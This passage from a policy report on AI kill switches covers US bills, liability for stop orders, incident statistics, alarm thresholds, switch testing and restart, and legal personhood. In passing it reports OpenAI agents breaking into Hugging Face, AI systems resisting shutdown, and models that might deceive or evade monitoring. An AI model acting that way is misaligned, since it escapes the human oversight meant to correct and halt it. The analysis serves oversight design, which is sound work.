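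The trigger is too broad in other respects. A loss of control includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, even if it does little or no harm. A shopping assistant that learned to recommend expensive products could meet that definition. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown in such a case, but the company would first have to decide whether it had an incident to report.

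A covered company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted three days. Officials who relied on these reports might not learn of a similar attack until more than a week after it ended, so they would need another source of warning.

#### Will companies obey?

The maximum fine of $20 million a day would ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from a model, which is about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year would make about $137 million a day and lose less than 15% of it to the fine. For the largest developers, a more serious threat is probably the clause that lets the Attorney General go to court, since a judge can order compliance and punish anyone who refuses.

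The draft doesn't count a small violation or technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late form. But the draft doesn't require companies to test whether they can shut their systems down, so a company might discover during an emergency that its switch doesn't work, repair it two weeks later and owe no penalty.

The bill has no clause on compensation or on restarting a model. It also sets no separate penalty for an employee who disables a switch, although the company would be breaking its duty to maintain the switch.

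### Other bills and proposals

Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave its use to the company. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea because another study could delay action.

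Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a power it could abuse, but it relies on the company to decide for itself to stop a profitable product. In early July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after shutting off a service that its agents had compromised.

The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns the organisations that use agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built them, monitoring them, and revoking their access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents, while for everyone else the standards would be guidance. The inventory may be the most useful part, because an organisation can't revoke an agent's access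 if it doesn't know the agent exists.

Several other proposals go further, as the table shows. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the proposed ban. The November proposals come from *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on the compliance blog Bureau of AI.

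| Proposal | What it would do about stopping | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a switch and let Homeland Security order its use | In a House committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require a switch that the company controls | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Set standards for finding agents and revoking their access | Introduced in the House on 9 September |
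| FRONTIER Act | Let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July; an updated version appeared in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Create an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" | Outline published on 19 November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban systems with dangerous abilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands | Announced on 3 September |
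| California's recommendations | Let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Published on 18 November; the governor-elect plans to work on them with the legislature from January |

In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

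Bureau of AI reported on 23 November that neither the two November bills nor California's recommendations had become law. Congress has passed none of the other bills in the table. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The proposed ban on superintelligence would regulate the system's abilities instead of its switch. That puts the burden on the developer before release, when stopping is easiest. But whether a system can subvert a shutdown depends partly on what it is connected to. The same model might be harmless in a chat window but able to disable its controls with an administrator's account, so a regulator would need to specify the model's access as well as the model itself.

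In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", covering training and any copies under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He issued an order on AI safety on 18 September 2026, two months before the state published its recommendations. The UK government rejected an amendment that would have put an emergency stop for AI into law.

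### Who pays for a wrongful stop or a failure to stop

Suppose a government orders a developer to shut down a model based on evidence that turns out to be wrong. A clinic whose booking system used the model has lost a week of appointments and wants compensation.

The clinic probably can't recover much under its contract, because developers' standard terms often exclude such losses. In the United States, a court can overturn an unlawful order, but the Federal Tort Claims Act generally bars damages for decisions that involve officials' policy judgement. The developer could argue that the government had taken its property without compensation, though courts are reluctant to accept this when an order restricts something dangerous. In the European Union, people can seek damages from EU institutions, but they normally have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect them.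 The clinic will probably bear the loss unless it has insurance.

Someone injured by a dangerous system that nobody stopped would usually claim negligence. They have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A company that ignored a clear alarm will have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care. Causation is harder to prove when the developer, the deployer and the cloud provider could each have stopped part of the activity. The developer might argue that blocking its model would not have prevented the harm, because the customer's program would have switched to another model.

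A legal duty to include a stop switch makes injury claims easier. In many US states, breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence or serve as evidence of it. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require injured people to prove negligence. They still have to prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, although courts may presume some of this in complex cases.

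The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If a hospital robot crushed a visitor's foot because its stop button failed, the visitor could claim compensation under it. The directive would not help a supplier that went unpaid because of an error by an AI agent that handles invoices, since companies can't claim and the loss is purely financial.

These rules also affect how readily a company stops a model. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that a model will cause £50 million of damage to outsiders over the next day, an expected loss of £5 million. Stopping it for the day would cost the developer £1 million and its customers £9 million. That is £10 million in total to avoid an expected loss of £5 million, so the developer should keep the model running and look for a less drastic measure.

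If the developer is liable for the damage but not for its customers' losses, it compares £1 million with £5 million and stops. If it is liable for neither, it compares £1 million with nothing and keeps going, and would do so even if the chance of damage were 90%.

Making developers pay for every needless stop would discourage such stops, but it could also make developers hesitate in a real emergency. It would be better to protect anyone who stops a system in good faith and on reasonable evidence from liability, and to use public funds to compensate customers who depend on the system when a government order proves unjustified. The AI Kill Switch Act does neither, and it doesn't settle who pays if an intruder uses a switch that the law required the company to build.

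### The case against a government switch, and the replies

Critics fear that a government could use the power against a company it dislikes or to silence a service during an election. The June directive makes this easier to imagine, because officials cut off two products on evidence that nobody outside could examine. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act can point to its list of triggers, its report to Congress and the access to the courts it provides as safeguards.

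These protections are weaker than they look. The two officials whom the Secretary must consult serve the same president. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it. The petition and decision can together take seven days, and the company loses if the Secretary doesn't answer. Under the bill, non-public information that companies submit is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, which protects trade secrets but could hide weak evidence. If an order expired after a few days unless a judge confirmed it, officials could still respond quickly but would have to show their evidence to someone outside the administration.

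A switch could also help attackers. This objection is strongest against a universal control inside chips, which Nvidia opposes, or a central button in a government office. The AI Kill Switch Act creates neither, and a developer that runs its own model can already turn it off. But the Act does create a new risk that an attacker could forge an emergency order. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply in June, which leaves little time to check whether an order is genuine. Officials and companies should agree beforehand on how to authenticate orders, and each company should also set up a way to authenticate its own stop commands.

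Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them, which supports the worry about false security. Supporters can still argue that a switch is worth requiring even if it sometimes fails, just as car brakes are worth requiring even though they fail on ice. But a legislature that has required a switch may feel less pressure to limit what the systems can reach, and such limits work even if nobody notices the danger in time.

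The objection with the most immediate consequences is that shutting down a model could also disable services that depend on it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under the AI Kill Switch Act they almost certainly wouldn't, because the revenue and cost tests exclude ordinary medical software. But that software may run on a covered model, so a shutdown order for the model could disable the software too.

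The bill tells the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown abilities, but its clause on emergency orders requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident. That clause should also require officials to consider who depends on the model, and to give hospitals and utilities time to switch to a backup unless the delay would cause greater harm. After an order, the bill requires notifying users "to the extent practicable", which is too late for a clinic that has no alternative.

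Supporters' best argument is that the government will intervene in an emergency whether or not Congress prepares for it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite OpenAI's July incident as evidence that safety planning can't rely on voluntary commitments alone. The June directive is an example of the government intervening without a dedicated law. Without such a law, the government can still intervene, but without the limits that critics want. This is a good reason to pass a law, though not necessarily this bill.

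### Perez's proposed duties

Perez would spread the duties more widely than any of these bills. His first group of proposals is meant to make sure that somebody can stop a dangerous system:

- Every place where an agent can be halted would need a working stop. For the invoice agent, this would include the company that uses it and the cloud provider as well as the model's developer.
- An authority could order an emergency stop at the level of infrastructure, for example by telling a cloud provider to suspend the machines an agent runs on. This would help when the deployer is unknown or refuses to act.
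- Supervising authorities and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends.

The right to evidence would address the main weakness of the June episode, which was that no independent party could check the government's claim or Anthropic's reply. It would also help before an emergency, because an authority that sees only what a company chooses to report will usually learn of dangers late.

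His second group of measures is for times when a stop fails. It includes redundancy and fallbacks that don't rely on AI, such as manual control of the desalination plants in his electricity example. Perez regards failure as normal in systems whose parts are complex and closely connected. Even if companies slowed the development of new models, as several company heads proposed in September, there would still need to be a way to stop existing ones.

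The duty to maintain a stop at every site could burden small businesses. A florist that rents an agent to answer emails shouldn't need a round-the-clock control room. The law could let the florist meet its duty with an account setting that the developer supplies, and require more of a company whose agent controls machinery or large payments. The infrastructure power also needs narrow limits to protect other services on the same cloud account.

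### A checklist for judging a draft law

1. **Act.** Does the draft distinguish halting one action, pausing, cutting off users, withdrawal and deletion? An authority should have to choose the least drastic one that would work, and deletion should need a separate decision.
2. **Coverage.** Does it cover a newly released model, one still in testing and one with published weights? Who has the duty when the developer can't reach the copies?
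3. **Tampering.** Does it penalise individuals who disable a switch, as well as companies that fail to maintain one?
4. **Trigger.** Can the authority act on strong evidence of danger before anyone is hurt? Test the wording on the June directive and the Hugging Face break-in, then on a trivial fault.
5. **Order.** Does it name the official who decides and a deputy, and give the company a quick way to check that an order is genuine?
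6. **Review.** How soon does somebody outside the government examine the evidence? Does the order expire if nobody confirms it?
7. **Dependent services.** Who finds out which hospitals, utilities and businesses rely on the system, and do they have a backup?
8. **Liability.** Who pays if the order is wrong, and does the draft protect people who stop a system in good faith?
9. **Penalty.** Is the fine larger than what the biggest company would earn by ignoring the order? If not, can a court compel it to stop?
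10. **Proof.** Must the company show regularly that the switch works, and preserve the records that investigators will need after a stop?
11. **Restart.** Who may allow the system to run again, and what must they see first?

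## Deciding when to stop, testing the switch and restarting

A law or company rule can give someone the power to stop an AI system, but that person still has to decide when to do so. In most reported cases of harm, nobody stops the system.

Perez studied incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms that a nonprofit maintains. The incidents go back to 2003. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified them. Perez removed 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm. That left 1,213, of which 972 (about 80%) had no stop. The table breaks down the other 241.

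| Who or what stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| The company that made or used it | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it posted racist messages, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Built-in cut-offs, the closest match to the popular idea of a kill switch, were the rarest of the five. The figure may understate how well they work, because a cut-off that acts in time often leaves no harm to report.

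The difference between a stop and no stop is small in some cases. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off duty within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already complete. He does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 as a stop, which came after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

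Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, either nobody had the authority to order a stop or nobody had built the technology for one.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
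| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Some of the physical harms would have happened even with a stop button. Of the 51 physical harms with a technical gap, 18 involved chatbots or similar systems, and most of those were cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since "no stop" is usually the right answer. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 on what stopped the system and 0.32 on feasibility. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and changed 5. Even so, the 80% figure is fairly stable, since settling the disputed cases the other way would raise it to 86%.

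The split between gaps in authority and technical gaps is less reliable. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a gap in authority, because the law gave victims no effective way to have it removed. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 incidents where they found authority missing. If those 249 counted as technical gaps, authority would be missing in 41% of the 632 incidents instead of 80%. The rule affects the results for physical harms much less, because deepfakes rarely cause them.

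The database also contains only reported incidents, and half of them date from 2024 or earlier. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved systems that acted over many steps with little supervision, including driverless cars. People stopped 32% of those systems, compared with 18% of the systems that only produced an output for somebody to use. Two incidents in the whole database involved a system that resisted being stopped. The database is therefore a poor guide to how often people will manage to stop the agents that companies began using in 2026.

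### How much evidence is enough

The 340 unused stops raise the question of when somebody should act. A simple way to set a trigger is to compare the cost of stopping with the harm a stop would prevent. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that shutting down an AI service for a day costs its owner and customers $5 million in total, and that the danger, if real, would cause $500 million of damage. Stopping is worthwhile if:

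probability of the danger × $500 million > $5 million

The threshold is 5 ÷ 500, or 1%. A manager who waits until the danger is more likely than not is using a threshold fifty times too high. If the stop would prevent only four-fifths of the damage, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 400, or 1.25%.

It is harder to know how likely the danger is when an alarm sounds. Suppose a monitoring program checks the service every hour and a real emergency is under way in one check out of 10,000. The program detects 99% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of the checks when nothing is wrong. Over 10,000 checks, which take about 14 months, it would produce:

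- real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Emergencies are so rare that just under 1% of the program's alarms are real (0.99 of about 101), even though it is 99% accurate. Detecting more of the real emergencies would barely raise that share, but reducing false alarms would raise it a lot.

| Monitoring program | False alarms in 10,000 checks | Chance that an alarm is real |
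|---|---|---|
| Detects 99%, false alarms 1% | 100 | 1.0% |
| Detects 99.9%, false alarms 1% | 100 | 1.0% |
| Detects 99%, false alarms 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent programs as in the first row, when both raise an alarm | 1 | 50% |

With the original program, shutting the whole service down after a single alarm is not quite worthwhile, because the expected saving is 0.98% of $500 million, or $4.9 million, and the shutdown costs $5 million. A cheaper partial stop would be worthwhile. If blocking the service's payments for an hour costs $50,000 and would prevent half the damage, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 250, or 0.02%, far below 0.98%. Blocking payments after all 101 alarms would cost about $5 million over the 14 months, for an expected saving of nearly $250 million.

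The partial stop also gives people time to look for other evidence. If a separate program confirms the alarm, the chance of a real emergency rises to about 50%, and a full shutdown is clearly justified. This holds only if the two programs fail independently, for example because they read different logs.

Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for dangerous behaviour by AI agents. A model may also be able to avoid the monitoring. Perez quotes a warning in Anthropic's own safety policy that future systems "might have strong capabilities for deception, manipulation and obfuscation of evidence". The calculation is still useful for seeing how low the threshold can be, but a company also needs triggers that its staff can recognise without estimating a probability. For an agent that pays invoices, they might be:

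- **Pause automatically** if the agent creates an account, tries to change its own permissions or stops producing logs.
- **Pause and call the duty manager** if payments to new suppliers exceed a daily limit, or if two suppliers report the same problem.
- **Shut down** if any activity continues after a pause, or if the agent's credentials turn up on a machine where they don't belong.

Legislators usually let the company judge whether its own trigger has been met. Perez found only two laws with a danger-based trigger that does not depend on the company's judgement. South Korea's covers imminent harm to life or body, and a transitional power in Vietnam applies when the authorities find serious harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, define some warning signs precisely. For example, developers must report a model that uses deception to subvert their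 controls or monitoring. They must tell an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But neither law specifies what the authority should do next or ensures that it has the power to intervene.

### Alarms that people explain away

In November 2014, operators at DuPont's plant in La Porte misread the pressure alarms, and gas alarms also failed to alert them. Workers had been trying to clear a blocked pipe that supplied methyl mercaptan, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019). They cleared it without realising, and the toxic liquid flowed into pipes meant for waste gas.

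The control-room operator thought water was causing the pressure to rise and asked two colleagues to help. The usual fix, opening the drain valves by hand, had worked many times before. Shortly after 3 a.m. someone, probably the shift supervisor, opened them, and methyl mercaptan poured out and killed him.

Three gas detectors then set off alarms on the control panel between 3:24 and 3:26. The operator acknowledged them but was still concentrating on the pressure, and he later could not remember any gas alarm. Staff had often heard such alarms and smelled the chemical daily without falling ill. The building had no sirens or warning lights linked to the detectors, so when another worker radioed for help, three colleagues ran in without breathing equipment. One of them died, and so did his brother, who went in after him. The worker who had called for help also died, bringing the deaths to four.

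Control room staff took about 40 minutes to realise how serious the release was. DuPont isolated the storage tank at 10:07, seven hours after the release began. The falling tank level could have revealed the source much earlier, but nobody looked at that data for hours.

Staff at an AI company would develop the same habit within months if they saw a hundred false alarms for every real one. Three changes would make a repeat less likely. The partial stop can be automatic, so it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The alarm can go to somebody who isn't busy repairing the fault. And before staff accept a routine explanation, they can check it against one other piece of data. If a clerk thinks a known software bug is causing duplicate payments, she can compare the day's total at the bank with the total the bug would produce.

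Even a precise written trigger may not be enough to make people stop. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report that 3.5–4% of landing approaches are unstable. Of the roughly 35 to 40 unstable approaches in every 1,000, pilots break off only one or two and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around.

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why. Pilots who had experienced both a landing and a go-around described one of them, chosen at random. Those who described a landing rated the danger at 2.4 on a six-point scale, while those who described a go-around rated it at 4.2. Pilots may remember an approach as less dangerous because the landing went well. Yet those who described a landing were much more likely to say afterwards that they had made the wrong decision.

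Fear of punishment doesn't explain much of pilots' reluctance to go around, since only 3–7% said their company reprimanded crews for it. Colleagues seem to matter more. Somebody had prompted the crew to go around in 56% of the go-arounds pilots described, compared with 13% of the landings. Many pilots also considered their airline's limits for a stable approach unrealistic. They had some reason to hesitate, because by crews' own accounts one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits.

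Blajev and Curtis recommend limits that reflect the actual danger and automatic alerts, which they think could be the most effective single measure. They also want managers to set targets for compliance and discuss every unstable landing with the crew without punishing anyone. A couple of airlines reported that their crews go around almost every time the rules require it, so the usual rate can be improved. An AI company can do the same by recording every time staff override a trigger. If they override it often and nothing goes wrong, the company should either change the trigger or find out whether it has just been lucky.

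### How often to test the switch

A stop button can fail months before anyone needs it. If a wire inside it breaks, the machine may keep running normally, and the fault stays hidden until somebody presses the button. Engineers look for such faults with a proof test, in which they operate the stop and check that the machine halts.

Suppose a switch develops a hidden failure once in 50 years on average, a rate that would put it in performance level c. Immediately after a successful test, the chance that the switch is broken is close to zero. A year later it is about 1 in 50, or 2%. An emergency could happen at any time in that year, so the average chance is half of 2%. The general formula is:

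chance of failure when needed ≈ time between tests ÷ (2 × average time to a hidden failure)

| Time between tests | Chance that the switch fails when needed |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,200 |
| One year | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| Five years | 5%, or 1 in 20 |

This assumes that the test finds every fault and that somebody repairs it immediately. Suppose the yearly test checks the button and the wiring but not the brake, and so misses a fifth of possible faults. Over 20 years of use, the faults it can find contribute an average of 0.8%, and the rest contribute about 4%. The total of 4.8% is nearly as bad as a thorough test every five years. Testing the whole chain from the button to the halted machine therefore matters as much as testing often.

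Changing the system around a software stop can break it. For example, a company might give an agent a new account that the stop command doesn't cover, or move the agent to a server that restarts it automatically. Because these failures come from changes rather than wear, the company should test the stop after every change to the agent's tools, accounts or servers. It should also test at regular intervals, in case somebody made a change without recording it.

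Few organisations seem to test whether they can shut down their AI systems. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it benefits from alarming results, and its respondents may not represent companies in general. But even if the true share were half as large, the lack of a tested shutdown method would be common.

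### A drill for an AI service

A proof test checks the equipment. A drill also checks whether people notice the danger, reach somebody with the authority to act, and manage without the system afterwards. For an agent that books hospital appointments, a drill could go like this:

1. List everything that depends on the agent. Darren Guccione, the head of the security company Keeper Security, tells ITPro that organisations should identify which critical processes use AI models, which providers they rely on, and what data and systems they connect to.
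2. Choose a quiet morning. Tell the senior doctors and appoint somebody who can end the drill at once, but don't warn the staff who are supposed to notice the problem.
3. Create a harmless sign of trouble. The agent might appear to book several operations for an invented patient.
4. Stop the agent with the real command. In a later drill, use the backup method, such as having a technician disconnect the server.
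5. Look for anything still active, including scheduled messages, other agents, and passwords or tokens that still work.
6. Run the appointment desk without the agent for four hours.
7. Restart under the normal rules, and compare the agent's records with the bookings that staff made by hand.

The hospital should first try the drill on a copy of the system to find faults that could harm patients. This will not find every fault, because the copy may have different accounts and connections from the live agent.

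Timing each stage shows which improvements would help most. These results are invented but plausible:

| Stage | Time taken | Actions by the agent, at one every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| From the first sign until somebody recognises it | 20 minutes | 120 |
| Until somebody with authority orders a stop | 25 minutes | 150 |
| Until staff send the command | 1 minute | 6 |
| Until the agent's last access token expires | 14 minutes | 84 |
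| **Total** | **60 minutes** | **360** |

A faster command could prevent at most 6 of these 360 actions. Letting the receptionist pause the agent herself could prevent up to 150, and shorter-lived tokens could prevent most of the last 84.

### Keeping the service going

People hesitate to stop a system if they have no other way to do its work. Suppose a hospital's AI agent makes 400 bookings a day and a receptionist needs six minutes for each. Without the agent, the hospital would need five people working eight hours each. If it can spare only two, they can make 160 bookings a day. The hospital should decide in advance which patients come first, and keep an up-to-date list of appointments on paper or on a computer that the agent cannot reach.

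Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to do this kind of planning. They would have to maintain a defined minimum service during an interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. Existing continuity rules cover emergencies and recovery, but he found none that requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. He also proposes that the supervising authority prepare its own plan, because it might otherwise depend on the model it needs to shut down.

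A model from another supplier can restore service faster than people can. In ITPro, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises against depending on a single provider. But two suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company or build on the same model. If a government withdraws a popular model, thousands of customers may also move to the same alternative on the same day and overload it. A drill should therefore include a few hours of real work on the replacement. In a real emergency, staff should change models only after checking that the problem was in the old model and not in its instructions.

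A company can also reduce the damage it has to repair after a stop. Perez suggests a delay before an action becomes final, but only if the action could do serious harm and waiting would not itself be dangerous. A bank could hold large transfers for an hour, and a database could keep deleted records for a month, so that somebody could still cancel the action if the stop came too late to prevent it. Organisations would also keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them.

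### Restarting: the Boeing 737 MAX

Every day of shutdown costs money, so the pressure that delays a stop can also lead operators to restart too soon. In aviation, the regulator decides when a grounded aircraft may fly again. The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months.

| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 13 March 2019 | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total |
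| Diagnosis | By October 2019 | Indonesian investigators published their final report on the first crash; flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor |
| Repair | 2019 and 2020 | Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to leave the pilots able to overcome it |
| Checking | June to September 2020 | FAA pilots made certification flights, the public commented on the proposed changes, and the head of the FAA flew the aircraft himself |
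| Conditional return | 18 November 2020 | The FAA lifted the grounding, subject to work on each aircraft and new training for pilots |

The FAA grounded the fleet on what Perez describes as preliminary evidence, but it required much more before letting the aircraft fly again. This is sensible when returning them to service too soon could kill hundreds of people, whereas an unnecessary grounding costs money. The extra time also let testers find problems that nobody had been looking for. In June 2019, simulator tests exposed a weakness in the flight-control computer that had played no part in the crashes, and Boeing redesigned the system so that two computers checked each other.

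After the grounding was lifted, airlines still had to install the new software, separate some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight with each aircraft before returning it to service. Pilots had to train in a simulator. The first US passenger flight was on 29 December 2020, and European regulators approved the aircraft's return in January 2021. These checks could not guarantee that the aircraft had no other faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a newly built 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that version.

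An AI system can restart in the same order, as Anthropic's models did in June 2026 when they returned in stages after a repair. Before repairing anything, the operator should copy the logs and settings so that investigators can still examine them. Someone also has to make sure the system stays off. Shutting a system down can itself create a danger, as it did at Lac-Mégantic, where shutting down a burning locomotive released a parked train.

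An AI system's failure is likely to be harder to diagnose than Boeing's was. Engineers could trace the nose-down commands to one sensor, but they often can't trace a model's output to particular parts of its weights. Retraining the model to fix one behaviour can change others. The operator should test the repaired system on the original incident, variations of it, and ordinary work. If nobody finds the cause, the system should return only with less access, so that the same failure would do less damage. An agent that made fraudulent payments, for example, might prepare payments for a person to send.

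A short trial proves little about rare failures. If the agent handles 300 invoices without repeating its mistake, the owner can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 invoices, which is 150 days' work at 200 a day. Most companies won't wait that long, so they should raise the agent's spending limit gradually and keep a person checking a sample of payments.

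The person who approves the restart should not be the one who made the repair or who loses money while the system is off. Perez proposes that every government stop order state the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the operator has met them. He also proposes that the order expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that the order is necessary, so that officials can't keep a product off the market by doing nothing.

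The trigger should be more sensitive for a while after a restart, because a failed repair makes another emergency more likely. If the chance of an emergency in the earlier example rises from 1 in 10,000 hourly checks to 1 in 1,000, the chance that an alarm from the same monitoring program is real rises from 1% to 9%. The expected saving from a full shutdown is then about $45 million, against a cost of $5 million, so a single alarm justifies switching the whole service off again.

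## Whether a machine that is a legal person could be switched off

The owner of a robot can switch it off today without giving the robot a reason or a hearing, because the law treats it as property. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) states that every legal system that has ruled on the matter classes AI systems as objects, which hold no rights or duties. If a legislature made some AI systems legal persons, their owners might lose some or all of that freedom, depending on which rights came with the new status.

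### What the European Parliament asked for in 2017

The idea reached a wide public through *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution that the European Parliament passed on 16 February 2017. The resolution deals with robot rights and kill switches in separate places and requires neither, but press reports gave the impression that Parliament wanted rights for robots and a compulsory kill switch to keep them in check.

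In paragraph 59 of its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study "all possible legal solutions" for compensating people whom robots harm. Five of the six it listed concern insurance, compensation funds and a register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth is a legal status "in the long run" under which at least the most sophisticated robots could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". In paragraph 56, Parliament said that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

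Kill switches appear in an annex, in a model licence that advises designers to include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. The licence doesn't specify who may use the switch or what state it should leave the robot in, and it doesn't mention electronic persons. In paragraph 39, Parliament warns that hacking or switching off a device implanted in the human body could kill the patient.

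Much of the confusion dates from January 2017, when only Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had voted. Szollosy (2017), in *Robots, AI, and the question of 'e-persons'*, quotes a Daily Mail headline that combined legal status for robots with switches that "must be fitted" to them. TheJournal.ie's *Robots should be given legal status as 'electronic persons'* also put both in its headline and attributed them to the EU. CNN's *Killing the immortal* presented them as parts of one proposal and called the switches mandatory. *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), a news agency report, said that members had "passed a resolution", although the full Parliament did not vote until five weeks later. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* page records that vote as 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions.

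Another account, in the International Business Times, linked the switches to robots used in warfare, but the resolution's principles are for robots in civil use. FIAMC's *Robots*, a reposted summary, more accurately described the switch as something a code should recommend, and electronic persons as a separate, long-term possibility.

The wording also changed before the final vote. The draft, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations". The text that Parliament adopted omitted that phrase but kept the duty to pay for damage, so it named no right that a robot could have used to resist being stopped.

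According to EUbusiness, the Commission did not have to propose a law but had to give reasons if it refused. It never proposed electronic personality, and in October 2020 Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The AI Act will, however, require a means of stopping high-risk systems.

### Turner's kill switch law and the Deem–Bryson debate

The lawyer Jacob Turner goes further than Parliament's advice to designers in his book *Robot Rules*, which sets out possible basic laws for AI, such as duties to make clear that a system is an AI and to explain part of its reasoning. His kill switch law could require AI systems to have a mechanism for safely interrupting their operation, temporarily or permanently. Safety matters because cutting the power to a drone or a chemical plant can itself cause damage. If the machine were a legal person, the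 law would have to treat temporary and permanent interruption differently.

At the IET's debate *Do we need a kill switch?*, held in London on 24 May 2017, the lawyer Mark Deem argued that questions of legal liability become impossible if people can't switch off the machine. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson replied that AI is there to work with humans, not against them, and that no emergency button is required.

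Deem is right that courts often blame people for harm they could have prevented, and that people can prevent little of the harm done by a machine they can't stop. But "impossible" is too strong, because the law already makes owners of some dangerous animals pay for injuries whether or not they could have restrained the animal, and it could treat owners of unstoppable robots the same way. Bryson's reply describes what designers intend, but an emergency stop is for when a machine does something they didn't intend, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

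### Legal personality comes in parts

Lawyers have argued for more than a century about why a company counts as a person. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, sorts their answers into three groups, and each suggests something different about switching a machine off:

- On the aggregate theory, a company is a convenient way for a group of people to deal with outsiders. This fits AI worst, because an AI system isn't a group of people.
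- The fiction and concession theories hold that a company is a person because the state made it one. A state that created electronic persons could then attach an off switch to the status from the start.
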